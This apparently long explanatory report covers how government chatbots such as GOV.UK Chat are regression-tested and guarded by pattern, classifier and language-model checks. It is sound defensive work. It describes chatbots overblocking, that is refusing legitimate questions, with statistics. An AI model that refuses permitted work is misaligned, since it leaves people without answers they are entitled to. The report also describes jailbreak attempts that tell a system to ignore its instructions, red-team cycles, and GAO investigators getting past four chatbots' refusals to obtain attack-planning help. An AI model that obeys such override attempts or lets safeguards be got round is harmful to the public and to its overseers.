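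Testing is still necessary after using any of these methods. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* lists cases in which a remedy made bad behaviour less frequent, but certain prompts, including some entirely harmless ones, could still trigger it.

### A regression test with four suites

A team can look for all this damage by running the old and new models on the same four suites of questions:

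- **Corrected errors:** held-out cases of the fault that the training was meant to fix, such as a missing income limit.
- **Ordinary questions:** a sample of real questions that the old model mostly answered well.
- **Refusals:** harmful requests and requests for personal advice, each paired with a similar question that the model should answer.
- **General ability:** replying in the user's language, reading a passage, following format instructions, recognising an irrelevant input and recalling well-known facts.

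Average scores can hide damage, so the team should also count negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) introduced this count for updates to language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that some updates produced negative flips in more than 60% of cases, and that flips were more common when the overall gain was small.

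In this invented example, the team has set its limits before seeing any results.

| Suite | Cases | Old model right | New model right | Negative flips | Fixed | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | 200 | 90 | 168 | 4 | 82 | 150 | Pass |
| Ordinary questions | 500 | 450 | 452 | 18 | 20 | 445 | Pass |
| Refusals | 200 | 188 | 161 | 31 | 4 | 184 | Fail |
| General ability | 400 | 312 | 308 | 22 | 18 | 300 | Pass |

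The new model gets 1,089 of the 1,300 cases right, up from 1,040, so a team that looked only at the total would release it. But in the refusal suite, it lost 31 correct responses and gained four. If the changes were random and equally likely to be gains or losses, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 200,000 tests. The 22 losses and 18 gains in general ability could easily be due to chance.

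Reports of negative flips use two denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all the cases, which gives 31/200, or 15.5%, for the refusal suite. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 31/188, or 16.5%. The difference between the two rates grows when the old model got fewer cases right. As the 2026 paper's title indicates, no single signal reliably predicts which answers an update will break, so the team has to rerun the cases.

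The team then reads the 31 flips. Suppose the new model gives personal advice in 27 of them and refuses a harmless question in the other four. The training set contained only full answers, which would explain the 27. The team adds refusals on several subjects, pairs each with an answerable question, and trains again from the base model. It also reads the 18 flips among the ordinary questions, even though that suite passed, because one of those answers could give a wrong deadline.

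After retraining, the team reruns all four suites, since the new refusals may have made the model too cautious about the income limit. It should train with several random seeds, as the Canadian results suggest, and test the exact version it plans to use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside any safety score, so that a judge's verdict on a reply that is just a stray letter doesn't count as evidence of danger. For a model that only sorts questions, the team can replace the free-text refusal suite with a test of whether the model puts harmful questions in the right category.

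## What do guardrails check, and where do they sit?

Better prompts and fine-tuning make unwanted answers less likely but can't rule them out, so developers also check the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. A team can add or tighten one of these guardrails without changing any answer that passes it, which makes guardrails easier to revise than a system prompt or the model's weights.

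### One question's route through GOV.UK Chat

In May 2026, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked GOV.UK Chat whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare, a scheme in which the government tops up what parents pay. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the answer left out the scheme's £100,000 income limit. In the documented design, a question like his goes through a pattern check, a jailbreak check, a question router and an output check.

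The pattern check uses regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe patterns of characters. In DSIT's example, the software treats any text with an @ symbol in the middle and no spaces as an email address. When the software rejects a question, it notifies the user and keeps the question out of the database of stored conversations. Neidle's question contains a salary, and Which? notes that users may include their salaries.

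An address written as "alex at example dot com" would get past that email pattern. DSIT accepts that the model will process any personal data the patterns miss, but considers it very likely that the output check would stop such data from reappearing in an answer. The team also filters the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK before indexing them, mainly to remove types of document likely to contain personal data.

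A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the system produce output its rules forbid, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and insult a minister. Before the 2024 web pilot, DSIT acknowledged that jailbreaks had occurred in internal testing and remained possible even with stronger guardrails. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a developer guide last updated in April 2026, describes a check in which a language model reads the question and returns "pass" or "fail", and the system blocks questions that fail. The guide doesn't give the message users see when a question is blocked, or the order in which the jailbreak check and the router run.

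The router, which sorts questions by the response they need, might return a greeting, ask the user to clarify, decline to give advice or start a search. Neidle's question is about a rule, so a search is the right choice. If he had asked whether to turn down the pay rise, the router should have treated this as a request for advice. The Government Digital Service wants users to get a useful next step even when they ask for advice, but the Which? writer who asked about inheritance tax at first received only "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that", probably from the router.

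After the search, the model drafts a full or partial answer and cites the GOV.UK content it used, which helps prevent invented links. The output check then passes the draft to a language model with a numbered list of rules against content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The checker returns "False" if the draft breaks no rules. Otherwise it returns "True" and the numbers of the broken rules, such as "3, 4", which the software converts into names for the developers.

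The user doesn't see a draft that fails the guardrails' checks. On her third attempt, the Which? writer got a content-guidelines message that suggested rephrasing. She reworded the question to ask how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and still got no answer.

### The decision to check every rule in one call

The developers decided on the output check in July 2024, after red teaming exposed problems they didn't believe they could solve by changing the prompt. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) describes the three designs they considered.

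| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Easy to see which rule failed, and each rule can have its own model | More tokens, cost and delay, and a risk of reaching the supplier's usage limits |
| One call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper, with fewer tokens | Harder to see what caused a verdict, and a complex prompt may fail |
| A fine-tuned checker | Accuracy and tailored responses | A large training set, retraining and extra running costs |

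Checking all the rules in a single call uses fewer tokens than checking each one separately. Suppose there are eight rules, each taking 200 tokens to explain, and a draft answer of 300 tokens. Checking each rule separately means sending the draft eight times, so the checker reads 8 × (200 + 300) = 4,000 tokens. A combined call sends the draft once, so the checker reads 8 × 200 + 300 = 1,900. Running the separate calls simultaneously would shorten the wait but use up the supplier's limits faster.

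The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o so that it could meet the live pilot date and still have time for testing. In the developers' tests, the combined check had good accuracy and used fewer resources than separate calls, although the decision record contains no figures. They had also done some preliminary fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 but dropped that option, noting that they would therefore have no evidence to compare it with the other two.

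The team worried more about false positives (harmless items that a guardrail blocks) than about false negatives (unwanted items that it lets through). False positives would make the chatbot less useful, while the team considered false negatives acceptable in a closed pilot. This was reasonable for a small group of invited users, but it doesn't justify tolerating the same misses in an app open to everyone. The team also postponed studying whether the order and priority of the rules affected the verdicts.

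The numbered output in the 2026 guide restores some of the transparency lost in a combined call, because developers can see which rules the checker flagged as broken. They can also paste the prompt into the supplier's test tool and ask the model to explain its verdict. The explanation may sound plausible without giving the real cause, so it is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing what went wrong.

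The team could have told users which rule an answer had broken, but chose a single general message. The message that Which? saw in 2026 still said that the answer might have been unclear or misleading, or might have amounted to professional advice. A user who doesn't know which of these applies can only guess how to rephrase the question.

Outsiders can't look up the rules either. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports that the team decided to publish the application's code but keep the prompts and some of the configuration private. Jailbreak tests had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, and the prompts also contain inflammatory examples of what the system must not produce. These are good reasons for secrecy, but without the prompts the public can't judge whether a rule against, say, political rhetoric also blocks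 legitimate questions about policy.

### Patterns, classifiers and language models

GOV.UK Chat's documented guardrails use patterns and language models. A third method is a small classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless".

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Text with a fixed shape, such as a card number | Almost no computing time, but someone has to maintain the patterns | Unusual spellings and anything that depends on meaning |
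| Small trained classifier | Text similar to its labelled examples, even in new wording | Little time per item, but a team has to collect and update the examples | Subjects, languages and tricks that the examples didn't cover |
| Language-model checker | Breaches of a rule written in ordinary language | A model call for each check, with the delay and expense that brings | Facts it has no access to, and sometimes a rule in a long list |

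A ban on personal financial advice shows how pattern matching, classifiers and language models differ as guardrails. A pattern can't reliably separate a rule such as "You must earn less than £100,000" from advice such as "You should earn less than £100,000", because "should" also appears in many harmless answers. A classifier might learn the distinction from a few thousand labelled answers. A language model can try to apply it by following a written instruction, which the team can change the same day.

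*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that combines many small detectors. Some classify a whole text, some extract details such as names and phone numbers, and others compare the text with reference documents. The detectors run in parallel, so together they take only as long as the slowest one. Another component then applies the customer's policy, which may be to mask a detail or show a warning instead of blocking the text.

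One purpose of GOV.UK Chat's pattern check is to reject personal data before a model processes it. Running everything in parallel would defeat that purpose, but a team can run the pattern check first and then run the others together.

Light classifiers and simple rules can't simply replace an LLM judge. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored thousands of model answers both ways. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.456, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The methods often disagreed, although the correlation doesn't show which was right more often.

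### Canada's layers and Singapore's shared service

AI Answers runs several kinds of guardrail on input before it reaches the model. In the Canada School of Public Service video, Hyma lists algorithmic checks, language models and moderation services, which are ready-made tools that screen text for harmful content. Together they check for personal information, general harms and harms specific to the Canadian government.

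Côté demonstrated the privacy check by typing that his name was Alex Smith, he had lost his passport and he wanted a call at a number he provided. AI Answers blanked out the name and number and replied, "To protect your privacy, your question was not sent to the AI service." It then prompted him to ask again without identifying details. The system could have sent the redacted question, since explaining how to replace a passport doesn't require a name. Blocking the question is safer in case the redaction missed something, but the user has to retype it.

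The name is harder to detect because names have no fixed format. The patterns that DSIT lists for GOV.UK Chat all describe items with a fixed format, so a question that included a name but none of these items would probably get through. Hyma doesn't specify which Canadian layer recognised the name. If that layer was a language model run by an outside supplier, the supplier would already have received the data that the check was meant to protect.

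AI Answers also handles harmless questions that it shouldn't answer. When Côté asked about the minimum age for a driving licence, it sent him to his provincial or territorial government, which is responsible for licences. AI Answers allows only three questions in a conversation, because models tend to drift as an exchange gets longer. After the model drafts an answer, output guardrails check it for accuracy, bias, quality and potential harm. The presentation doesn't explain how the accuracy check works or give an error rate for any of the layers.

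Singapore has tried offering guardrails to many agencies at once. *Sentinel*, a May 2025 product page from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, describes a cloud platform that screens the text of government AI applications for unsafe content. The platform combines open-source filters with GovTech's own filters for risks specific to the public sector. GovTech called it a proof of concept and a first line of defence.

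A shared service saves each agency from building and maintaining its own filters. A correction to it can protect every application that uses it, but a mistake can also affect them all. Agencies also need different rules, since a careers service has to give the kind of personal advice that a tax chatbot must refuse. An agency that used a platform like Sentinel would probably still need its own check for the rules specific to its service.

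### Streaming an answer and checking it whole

GOV.UK Chat's output check runs on the complete answer, so users see nothing until the whole answer has been generated and checked. Streaming, which displays text as the model produces it, would let them start reading sooner. It tested well with users, but the Government Digital Service expects that redesigning its guardrails for streaming will take substantial work.

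Streamed answers are difficult to check because an answer can go wrong at any point. Suppose the first four sentences explain the £100,000 limit correctly and the fifth tells the parent to cut their hours. The parent will have read most of the answer before the checker can find the fault. Deleting the text then wouldn't undo what the parent had read, and an answer that vanished halfway would be confusing.

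One compromise is to check each sentence before showing it. The first sentence then appears quickly, but a five-sentence answer needs five checks instead of one. This method also handles faults that span several sentences badly. "You can get 30 hours" may be misleading alone but fine once the next sentence adds the income limit, so a strict checker would block good answers and a lenient one would start showing answers that never mention the limit. A team could check sentence by sentence for personal data or abusive language and keep the full check for subjects where an error would do serious harm, but answers on those subjects would be as slow as before.

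### Blocking an answer or having it rewritten

When a draft fails a guardrail check, GOV.UK Chat blocks it and leaves the user to try again. A system could instead discard the draft and generate another, or tell a model what was wrong and ask for a corrected version.

Verma and colleagues compared these automatic methods. Four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions on subjects such as health, finance and law. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. Of 4,276 answers, 426 scored below the overall pass mark of 7. The researchers used each method to try to repair these answers, with up to three attempts. A separate LLM judge rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the failing answers averaged 4.70 before repair.

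| Method | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on the five fixable qualities | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Rewrite by a separate safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Rewrite by the original model with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |

The safety-tuned model repaired nearly every answer but reduced usefulness by 22.3%. The original model kept its answers useful but repaired fewer of them. In 21 cases, about one in twenty, its rewriting made the answer worse.

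The advantage of rewriting depends heavily on what counts as a repair. The "fixable" column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which more than 80% of the original answers had failed. Without those three, simply trying again succeeded four times out of five, and giving the original model feedback added only about seven points. The researchers also work for the company that makes the tool and graded the results on its own scale. The safety-tuned model was told to satisfy all eight qualities on that scale, so its high pass rate partly measures how well it followed those instructions. GPT-5.2 judged usefulness and had also written some of the answers.

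For a public service, rewriting makes most sense for faults of tone or format, where the facts can stay the same. It's riskier when the model has to remove advice, because it may also remove a fact the user needs, such as an income limit. The system therefore has to check the rewritten answer again, including its facts, and the user has to wait through each round of writing and checking. Blocking is quicker and more predictable, but someone with a legitimate question then gets no answer.

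### When a fluent answer omits the exception

According to LBC, GOV.UK Chat told Neidle that he would still be eligible after the pay rise because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". The scheme does have a limit, but Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) points out that parents lose eligibility only when their adjusted net income is over £100,000. Adjusted net income includes some income besides salary and excludes certain deductions. A rise from £99,000 to exactly £100,000 might therefore leave Neidle eligible, but £50 of savings interest could take him over the limit. The chatbot may have reached the right conclusion for a false reason, without warning him how close he was to the limit.

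The answer contained no personal data, illegal advice or political rhetoric, so an output check for these would pass it. The wording of the content-guidelines message suggests that the checker also looks for misleading answers. But it can detect a missing income limit only if it is given the limit. According to the developer guide, the checker compares the response with the rules, and the guide doesn't mention the retrieved passages.

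A check against the source text would give the checker those passages. It could split Neidle's answer into two claims, that he remains eligible and that the scheme has no upper limit, and compare each with them. If the passages included the £100,000 limit, they would contradict the second claim and the check could block the answer. If the search had missed that passage, the claim would only be unsupported. A strict check would still block the answer, but one using the lenient scoring rule described earlier, which counts only contradictions against an answer, would let it through. IBM's OneShield includes detectors that compare text with verified sources in this way.

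Suppose the answer had been only "Yes, you would still be eligible." Checking its claims would find no fault, because nothing in it contradicts the guidance. To catch the omission, the checker has to list the conditions in the guidance passages, decide which could change the result for this user, and look for each of those in the answer. This takes more computing than checking claims. It also takes more judgement, because an answer that included every condition would be too long to be useful.

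Even this check depends on what the search returns. When the Which? writer asked about tax on rental income, the answer didn't mention Making Tax Digital, a set of reporting rules that has applied to landlords earning more than £50,000 since April 2026. She then asked about those rules directly and got a detailed answer with the thresholds and dates. GOV.UK had the information, but if the first search didn't return it, a checker given only the retrieved passages couldn't have detected the omission.

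## How is a guardrail built and tested before there are real users?

A team can test a guardrail that detects card numbers by their pattern with a handful of made-up numbers. A guardrail that judges meaning needs thousands of example questions, both ones it should block and ones it should allow, but before launch no users have asked any. A team can use a language model to write these examples, which are called synthetic data.

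### Building GovTech Singapore's off-topic guardrail

GovTech Singapore used synthetic data to build a guardrail that stops people from using a specialised chatbot for unrelated tasks. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that writes computer code on request. The code may be harmless, but a chatbot that answers anything could also give medical or legal advice.

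The developers first defined misuse in words, counting a question as off-topic if it was irrelevant to the subject or purpose in the chatbot's system prompt. This definition works for many chatbots because the classifier reads each one's system prompt together with the question. They also listed cases likely to cause trouble, such as very short or vague questions, questions in several languages and deliberate attempts to get round the limits.

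Next, the developers had GPT-4o write more than 2 million pairs of a system prompt and a user's question, half on-topic and half off-topic. For a childcare chatbot, "Do I keep my 30 hours during maternity leave?" would be on-topic and "Write me a cover letter" would not. Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write many examples, so the developers varied the subject, length and style and added random words to the instructions. They used only a small part of these pairs in their experiments.

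They then trained two small classifiers on the pairs. The bi-encoder converts the system prompt and the question into separate lists of numbers, then uses both lists to predict whether the texts belong together. The cross-encoder processes both texts as a single sequence, so it can relate a word in the question directly to a word in the system prompt. Each classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per question on a modest graphics processor, which would add little to GOV.UK Chat's already long response time.

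Both classifiers estimate the probability that a question is off-topic, as a score between 0 and 1. The agency running the chatbot chooses a threshold, and the guardrail blocks any question that scores above it. In GovTech's internal user studies, typical thresholds were between 0.4 and 0.6. GovTech has run the guardrail internally since September 2024, but Chua and colleagues give no error rates from that use.

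### High scores on synthetic questions, lower ones elsewhere

Precision and recall, applied earlier to the facts in an answer, here apply to what a guardrail blocks. Precision is the share of blocked items that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted items that the guardrail blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

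Here $TP$ is the number of unwanted items blocked, $FP$ the number of harmless items blocked, $FN$ the number of unwanted items let through and $TN$ the number of harmless items let through.

Chua and colleagues tested their classifiers and several simpler methods on 17,201 synthetic pairs held out from training. They don't report false positive rates, so the rates in the last column are estimates based on precision and recall, assuming that half of these pairs were off-topic, as in the full collection.

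| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini, asked to label each question | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, told in its instructions to refuse off-topic questions | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6% |
| Similarity of embeddings, without training | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Cross-encoder before training | 0.53 | 0.93 | 82% |

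The untrained cross-encoder is an extreme case of overblocking, or refusing questions that the system should answer. It blocked 93% of the off-topic questions, but also about four out of five legitimate ones. Training reduced the share of legitimate questions blocked to about one in a hundred. The trained classifiers also blocked far fewer legitimate questions than GPT-4o Mini, a much larger model.

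The scores stayed high on synthetic pairs from other language models. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the cross-encoder had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.97.

Both classifiers' scores fell on JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts written by other researchers. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. By this measure, the bi-encoder fell from 0.99 on the synthetic pairs to 0.92, and the cross-encoder fell from 0.99 to 0.80. The cross-encoder had a slightly better F1 on the synthetic test, so a team that chose its design from synthetic scores alone would have picked the one that did worse on outside prompts.

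One likely reason for the drop is that GPT-4o wrote both the training questions and the main test questions, so a classifier could do well by learning how GPT-4o writes off-topic questions. The questions may also have been too easy. "Write me a Python program" is plainly off-topic for a healthcare chatbot. It is harder to tell whether a question about maternity pay is off-topic for a childcare chatbot.

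The outside test also measured a somewhat different task. Chua and colleagues paired each outside prompt with a random system prompt, so a harmless request for a recipe could have been paired with instructions for a healthcare chatbot. The request would be off-topic there, but JailbreakBench labels it harmless, so blocking it would count as an error unless the researchers changed the label, which they don't describe doing. Some of the drop may therefore come from the labels rather than the classifiers.

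Three other tests consisted mostly of harmful prompts, and the random pairing probably made them easier because a harmful prompt is nearly always unrelated to a randomly chosen system prompt. The bi-encoder blocked 99% of the prompts in one collection and 97% in another, and the cross-encoder blocked 83% and 78%. These results show that the classifiers recognise a change of subject, but they might not recognise harm within the subject. For example, a parent who asks a childcare chatbot how to conceal income above £100,000 is on-topic, so another check has to catch the question. The collections also contained so few harmless prompts that a guardrail that blocked everything would have had almost perfect results.

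Both classifiers did worst on the third collection, with recall of 86% for the bi-encoder and 74% for the cross-encoder. Its prompts came from LionGuard, a project on unsafe content specific to Singapore. Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English and warn that other languages and cultures may need their own examples. They also tested single questions, not conversations, and point out that "off-topic" means little for a chatbot with a very broad purpose. An off-topic check would therefore probably protect GOV.UK Chat less than a chatbot for one agency.

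### Why most blocks can be wrong

Half of GovTech's synthetic questions were off-topic. Real users of a public service ask off-topic questions much less often, so a larger share of the questions the guardrail blocks will be legitimate, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions, of which 2% are unwanted. A guardrail with 95% recall catches 190 of the 200 unwanted questions. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also blocks 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The bi-encoder achieved about this recall and false positive rate on synthetic data. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of unwanted questions.

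| Share unwanted | Unwanted questions | Caught | Harmless questions blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 2% | 200 | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

When only one question in a thousand is unwanted, about nine in ten blocks are wrong. Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore doesn't predict precision in use. Before launch, a team doesn't know the true share of unwanted questions, but it can use the recall and false positive rate from its tests to calculate precision for several plausible shares.

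A guardrail with a false positive rate of 1% would have wrongly blocked about 150 of the more than 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat had received by its official launch. Four such guardrails in a chain, if their errors were independent, would wrongly block almost 4% of harmless questions. The team therefore needs to measure the false positive rate of the whole chain and of each guardrail.

### How the threshold depends on the cost of each error

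Raising the threshold lets through more harmless questions and more unwanted ones. A team can weigh the two errors by deciding how many wrong blocks it would accept to prevent one miss. The counts in this table are invented, again for 10,000 questions of which 200 are unwanted. In the last three columns, each wrong block counts as 1 and each miss counts as 1, 10 or 100.

| Threshold | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Total cost, miss = 1 | Total cost, miss = 10 | Total cost, miss = 100 |
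|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 245 | 253 | 325 | 1,045 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 98 | 108 | 198 | 1,098 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 59 | 71 | 179 | 1,259 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 29 | 47 | 209 | 1,829 |

If a miss is no worse than a wrong block, as might be true of a request for a recipe, a threshold of 0.95 causes the least harm overall. If a miss is a hundred times worse, perhaps because the chatbot would reveal someone's address, a threshold of 0.2 does.

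The general rule compares two expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a question is unwanted, $B$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless question and $M$ the cost of missing an unwanted one. Blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$, and letting the question through has an expected cost of $pM$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + M}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the team should block content when its probability of being harmful is above 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the team should block above 1/11, or about 0.09.

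The classifier's score gives this probability only if the score is calibrated, so that about 80% of the questions scoring 0.8 really are unwanted. Chua and colleagues found the cross-encoder's scores well calibrated on synthetic data, but half of that data was off-topic. If the share of unwanted questions in real use is $\pi$, a score $s$ from such a classifier has to be converted:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

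If 2% of questions are unwanted, a question with a score of 0.5 has only a 2% probability of being unwanted. To block questions whose real probability is above 9%, the team needs a score threshold of about 0.83, close to the 0.8 that works best in the table's middle case. GovTech's usual range of 0.4 to 0.6 may therefore suit its own applications but be too strict for a service with little misuse.

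The conversion assumes that the synthetic questions, both unwanted and harmless, resemble their real counterparts. The JailbreakBench results are a reason to doubt this. Chua and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold in a pilot with real questions and labelling some of those questions to retrain the classifier.

Chua and colleagues suggest running a fast classifier on every question and sending only the uncertain cases to a more accurate one. The system could also ask the user to clarify an uncertain question, which would make a false positive less harmful.

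### Testing for overblocking

Ordinary questions are a weak test for overblocking, because few of them resemble the questions a guardrail should block. A public body has to discuss firearms certificates, controlled drugs, domestic abuse and the penalties for fraud, and a guardrail that reacts to alarming words could easily block people who need that guidance. Experts can write harmless questions on these subjects and pair each with a similar question that the system should refuse. For example, they could pair "What happens if I forgot to declare some income?" with "How do I stop HMRC finding out about my income?"

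The team should report the false positive rate on these difficult questions separately from the rate on ordinary ones. If a tenth of the test questions are difficult and the guardrail wrongly blocks 10% of those but none of the others, the overall rate is only 1%, which would hide a serious problem for people who ask about domestic abuse.

Rules against advice need the same kind of test. GOV.UK Chat probably overblocked when it refused the Which? writer's reworded question about inheritance tax. GOV.UK explains which gifts and reliefs reduce the value of an estate, so the system could have described the rules without recommending any particular gift or relief.

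### Training a guardrail on a written policy

Many off-topic questions are easy to recognise, but a rule that a department has written for itself is often harder to apply, because a permitted answer and a forbidden one can differ by a few words. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026), of the company Plurai, describe a way to generate training examples close to that boundary, starting with only a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples.

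A language model first lists the ways cases can vary and the possible values for each. For a rule against personal financial advice, cases might vary by which benefit they involve and how directly the answer recommends something. The program picks one of these values at random, chooses whether the case should obey or break the rule, and has the model write a difficult case that fits, with an explanation.

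Other copies of the model then check whether the label is right. One copy, the advocate, always defends the intended label, while several judges assess the case over multiple rounds. The program accepts the case only if all the judges agree with the label. Otherwise, it has the case rewritten using their objections, and discards it if it still fails after a set number of attempts.

One rule in the experiments required a special reply when a user had repeated or rephrased the same message three times. The model wrote a conversation that was meant to have too few repetitions, in which a user asked three questions about whether changing a bet would raise or lower the payout. The judges disagreed about whether opposite questions counted as rephrasings. In the new version, the user's last question was about something else, which removed the ambiguity. Policies for human staff contain the same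 kind of ambiguity, and a team that reads the judges' disagreements may find that the rule itself needs rewriting.

Mazza and Levi fine-tuned small models on the accepted cases. They then tested the models on cases that people had written or labelled, and on new synthetic cases that a person had checked. The table compares the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano before and after fine-tuning with that of GPT-5-mini, a larger model that they did not fine-tune.

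| Task | Test cases | GPT-4.1-nano before | GPT-4.1-nano after | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | Human | 52% | 96% | 94% |
| | Synthetic | 60% | 93% | 90% |
| Employees' locations | Human | 70% | 87% | 87% |
| | Synthetic | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Instructions for a plan | Human | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| | Synthetic | 53% | 98% | 93% |
| Health rules | Human | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| | Synthetic | 91% | 99% | 94% |

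Fine-tuning greatly improved the small model on every task, but the model's advantage over GPT-5-mini was much less certain. On the human cases, the two models tied on one task and differed by one or two points on two others, which is about two or three cases each. Mazza and Levi write that their models consistently outperform large commercial ones, a stronger claim than these results support. A small model that only matches a larger one could still be useful, since it runs faster and costs less.

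The fine-tuned model again did better on synthetic cases than on human-written ones in three of the four tasks. GPT-5-mini had never seen the training data, yet its accuracy on the health rules also rose from 73% on the human-written cases to 94% on the synthetic ones, so resemblance to that data can't fully explain the difference. The synthetic cases for that task were probably easier, although the method was designed to produce difficult ones. A government team that uses this approach should have people write some of the test cases and judge the guardrail by its results on those.

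The tests covered single, narrow rules, such as never revealing an employee's GPS coordinates. A team with a long list of rules, like GOV.UK Chat's, could train a small classifier for each one, but would then have to keep them all up to date.

### Red teaming as a cycle

Red teaming can find kinds of misuse that developers did not think to cover with synthetic data. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits public spending for Congress, notes that the term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates an adversary's attack. It says that red teaming for generative AI is closer to penetration testing, which tests how secure a system is.

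Red teaming improves the system only if the developers fix the failures and test again. Suppose testers try 200 times to make a chatbot insult a minister and succeed 12 times. The developers add those 12 attempts and similar ones to the guardrail's training examples. On the retest, none of the original 200 attempts works, but 7 of 200 new ones do, so the guardrail has probably learned the wording of the old attacks better than the rule behind them. It also blocks 19 of 500 harmless questions about ministers, up from 4 before the fix. The developers need another round, this time adding both harmless questions and attacks to the training examples. They should keep the original attacks, the new attacks and the 500 harmless questions as regression tests.

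Testers can find more if they know how the guardrails work. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute between May and August 2025 to test the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The company gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, and internal guidance on its safety policies. Testers can use a model without guardrails to see what the safeguards have to stop. If it produces something harmful and the protected version doesn't, they know the safeguards made the difference.

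Before the 2024 web pilot, the GOV.UK Chat team also had help from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government technical team, and from the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). DSIT did not rule out successful jailbreaks and said the team would monitor the system throughout the pilot. It also said that a typical user was very unlikely to see harmful output, because someone would have to force the system to produce it. The testing was expert but not fully independent, because the institute and the Government Digital Service belong to the same department.

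Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 ministerial answer to the House of Lords about the later work. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the team had worked with the AI Security Institute and Anthropic on guardrails and red teaming, and that the system had prevented all attempts to get round its safeguards during the October 2025 pilot. Anthropic supplies the chatbot's model, so it has useful knowledge of the model's weaknesses but also an interest in a good result.

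The minister's answer does not include the number of attempts or how they were found. A team that counts only the questions its guardrails flagged will always find that it blocked every attempt, because attacks the guardrails missed are not counted. To avoid this, reviewers have to read a random sample of the questions that passed. Pilot users may also have had little reason to attack the system, since most probably wanted information about a public service.

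### Attackers who adapt

The questions in a fixed test set don't change when the guardrail blocks them, but an attacker who is refused can try something else. Even without changing approach, an attacker can get through by repetition. If a guardrail catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

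GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of four commercial systems, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in the spring of that year. Investigators sought help planning a violent attack and obtained usable information from all four. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators persisted and got around them each time with techniques already in common use, taking less than 12 hours per platform.

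MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios and kept the prompts and bypass methods secret. GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials for statistical significance and that its tests didn't support comparisons among the platforms. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes errors in some of the material, including maps and the date of an event.

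Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring such an advantage was outside its scope. Such a comparison matters for judging how dangerous the chatbots are, but less for judging their guardrails, which were supposed to stop the requests and did not.

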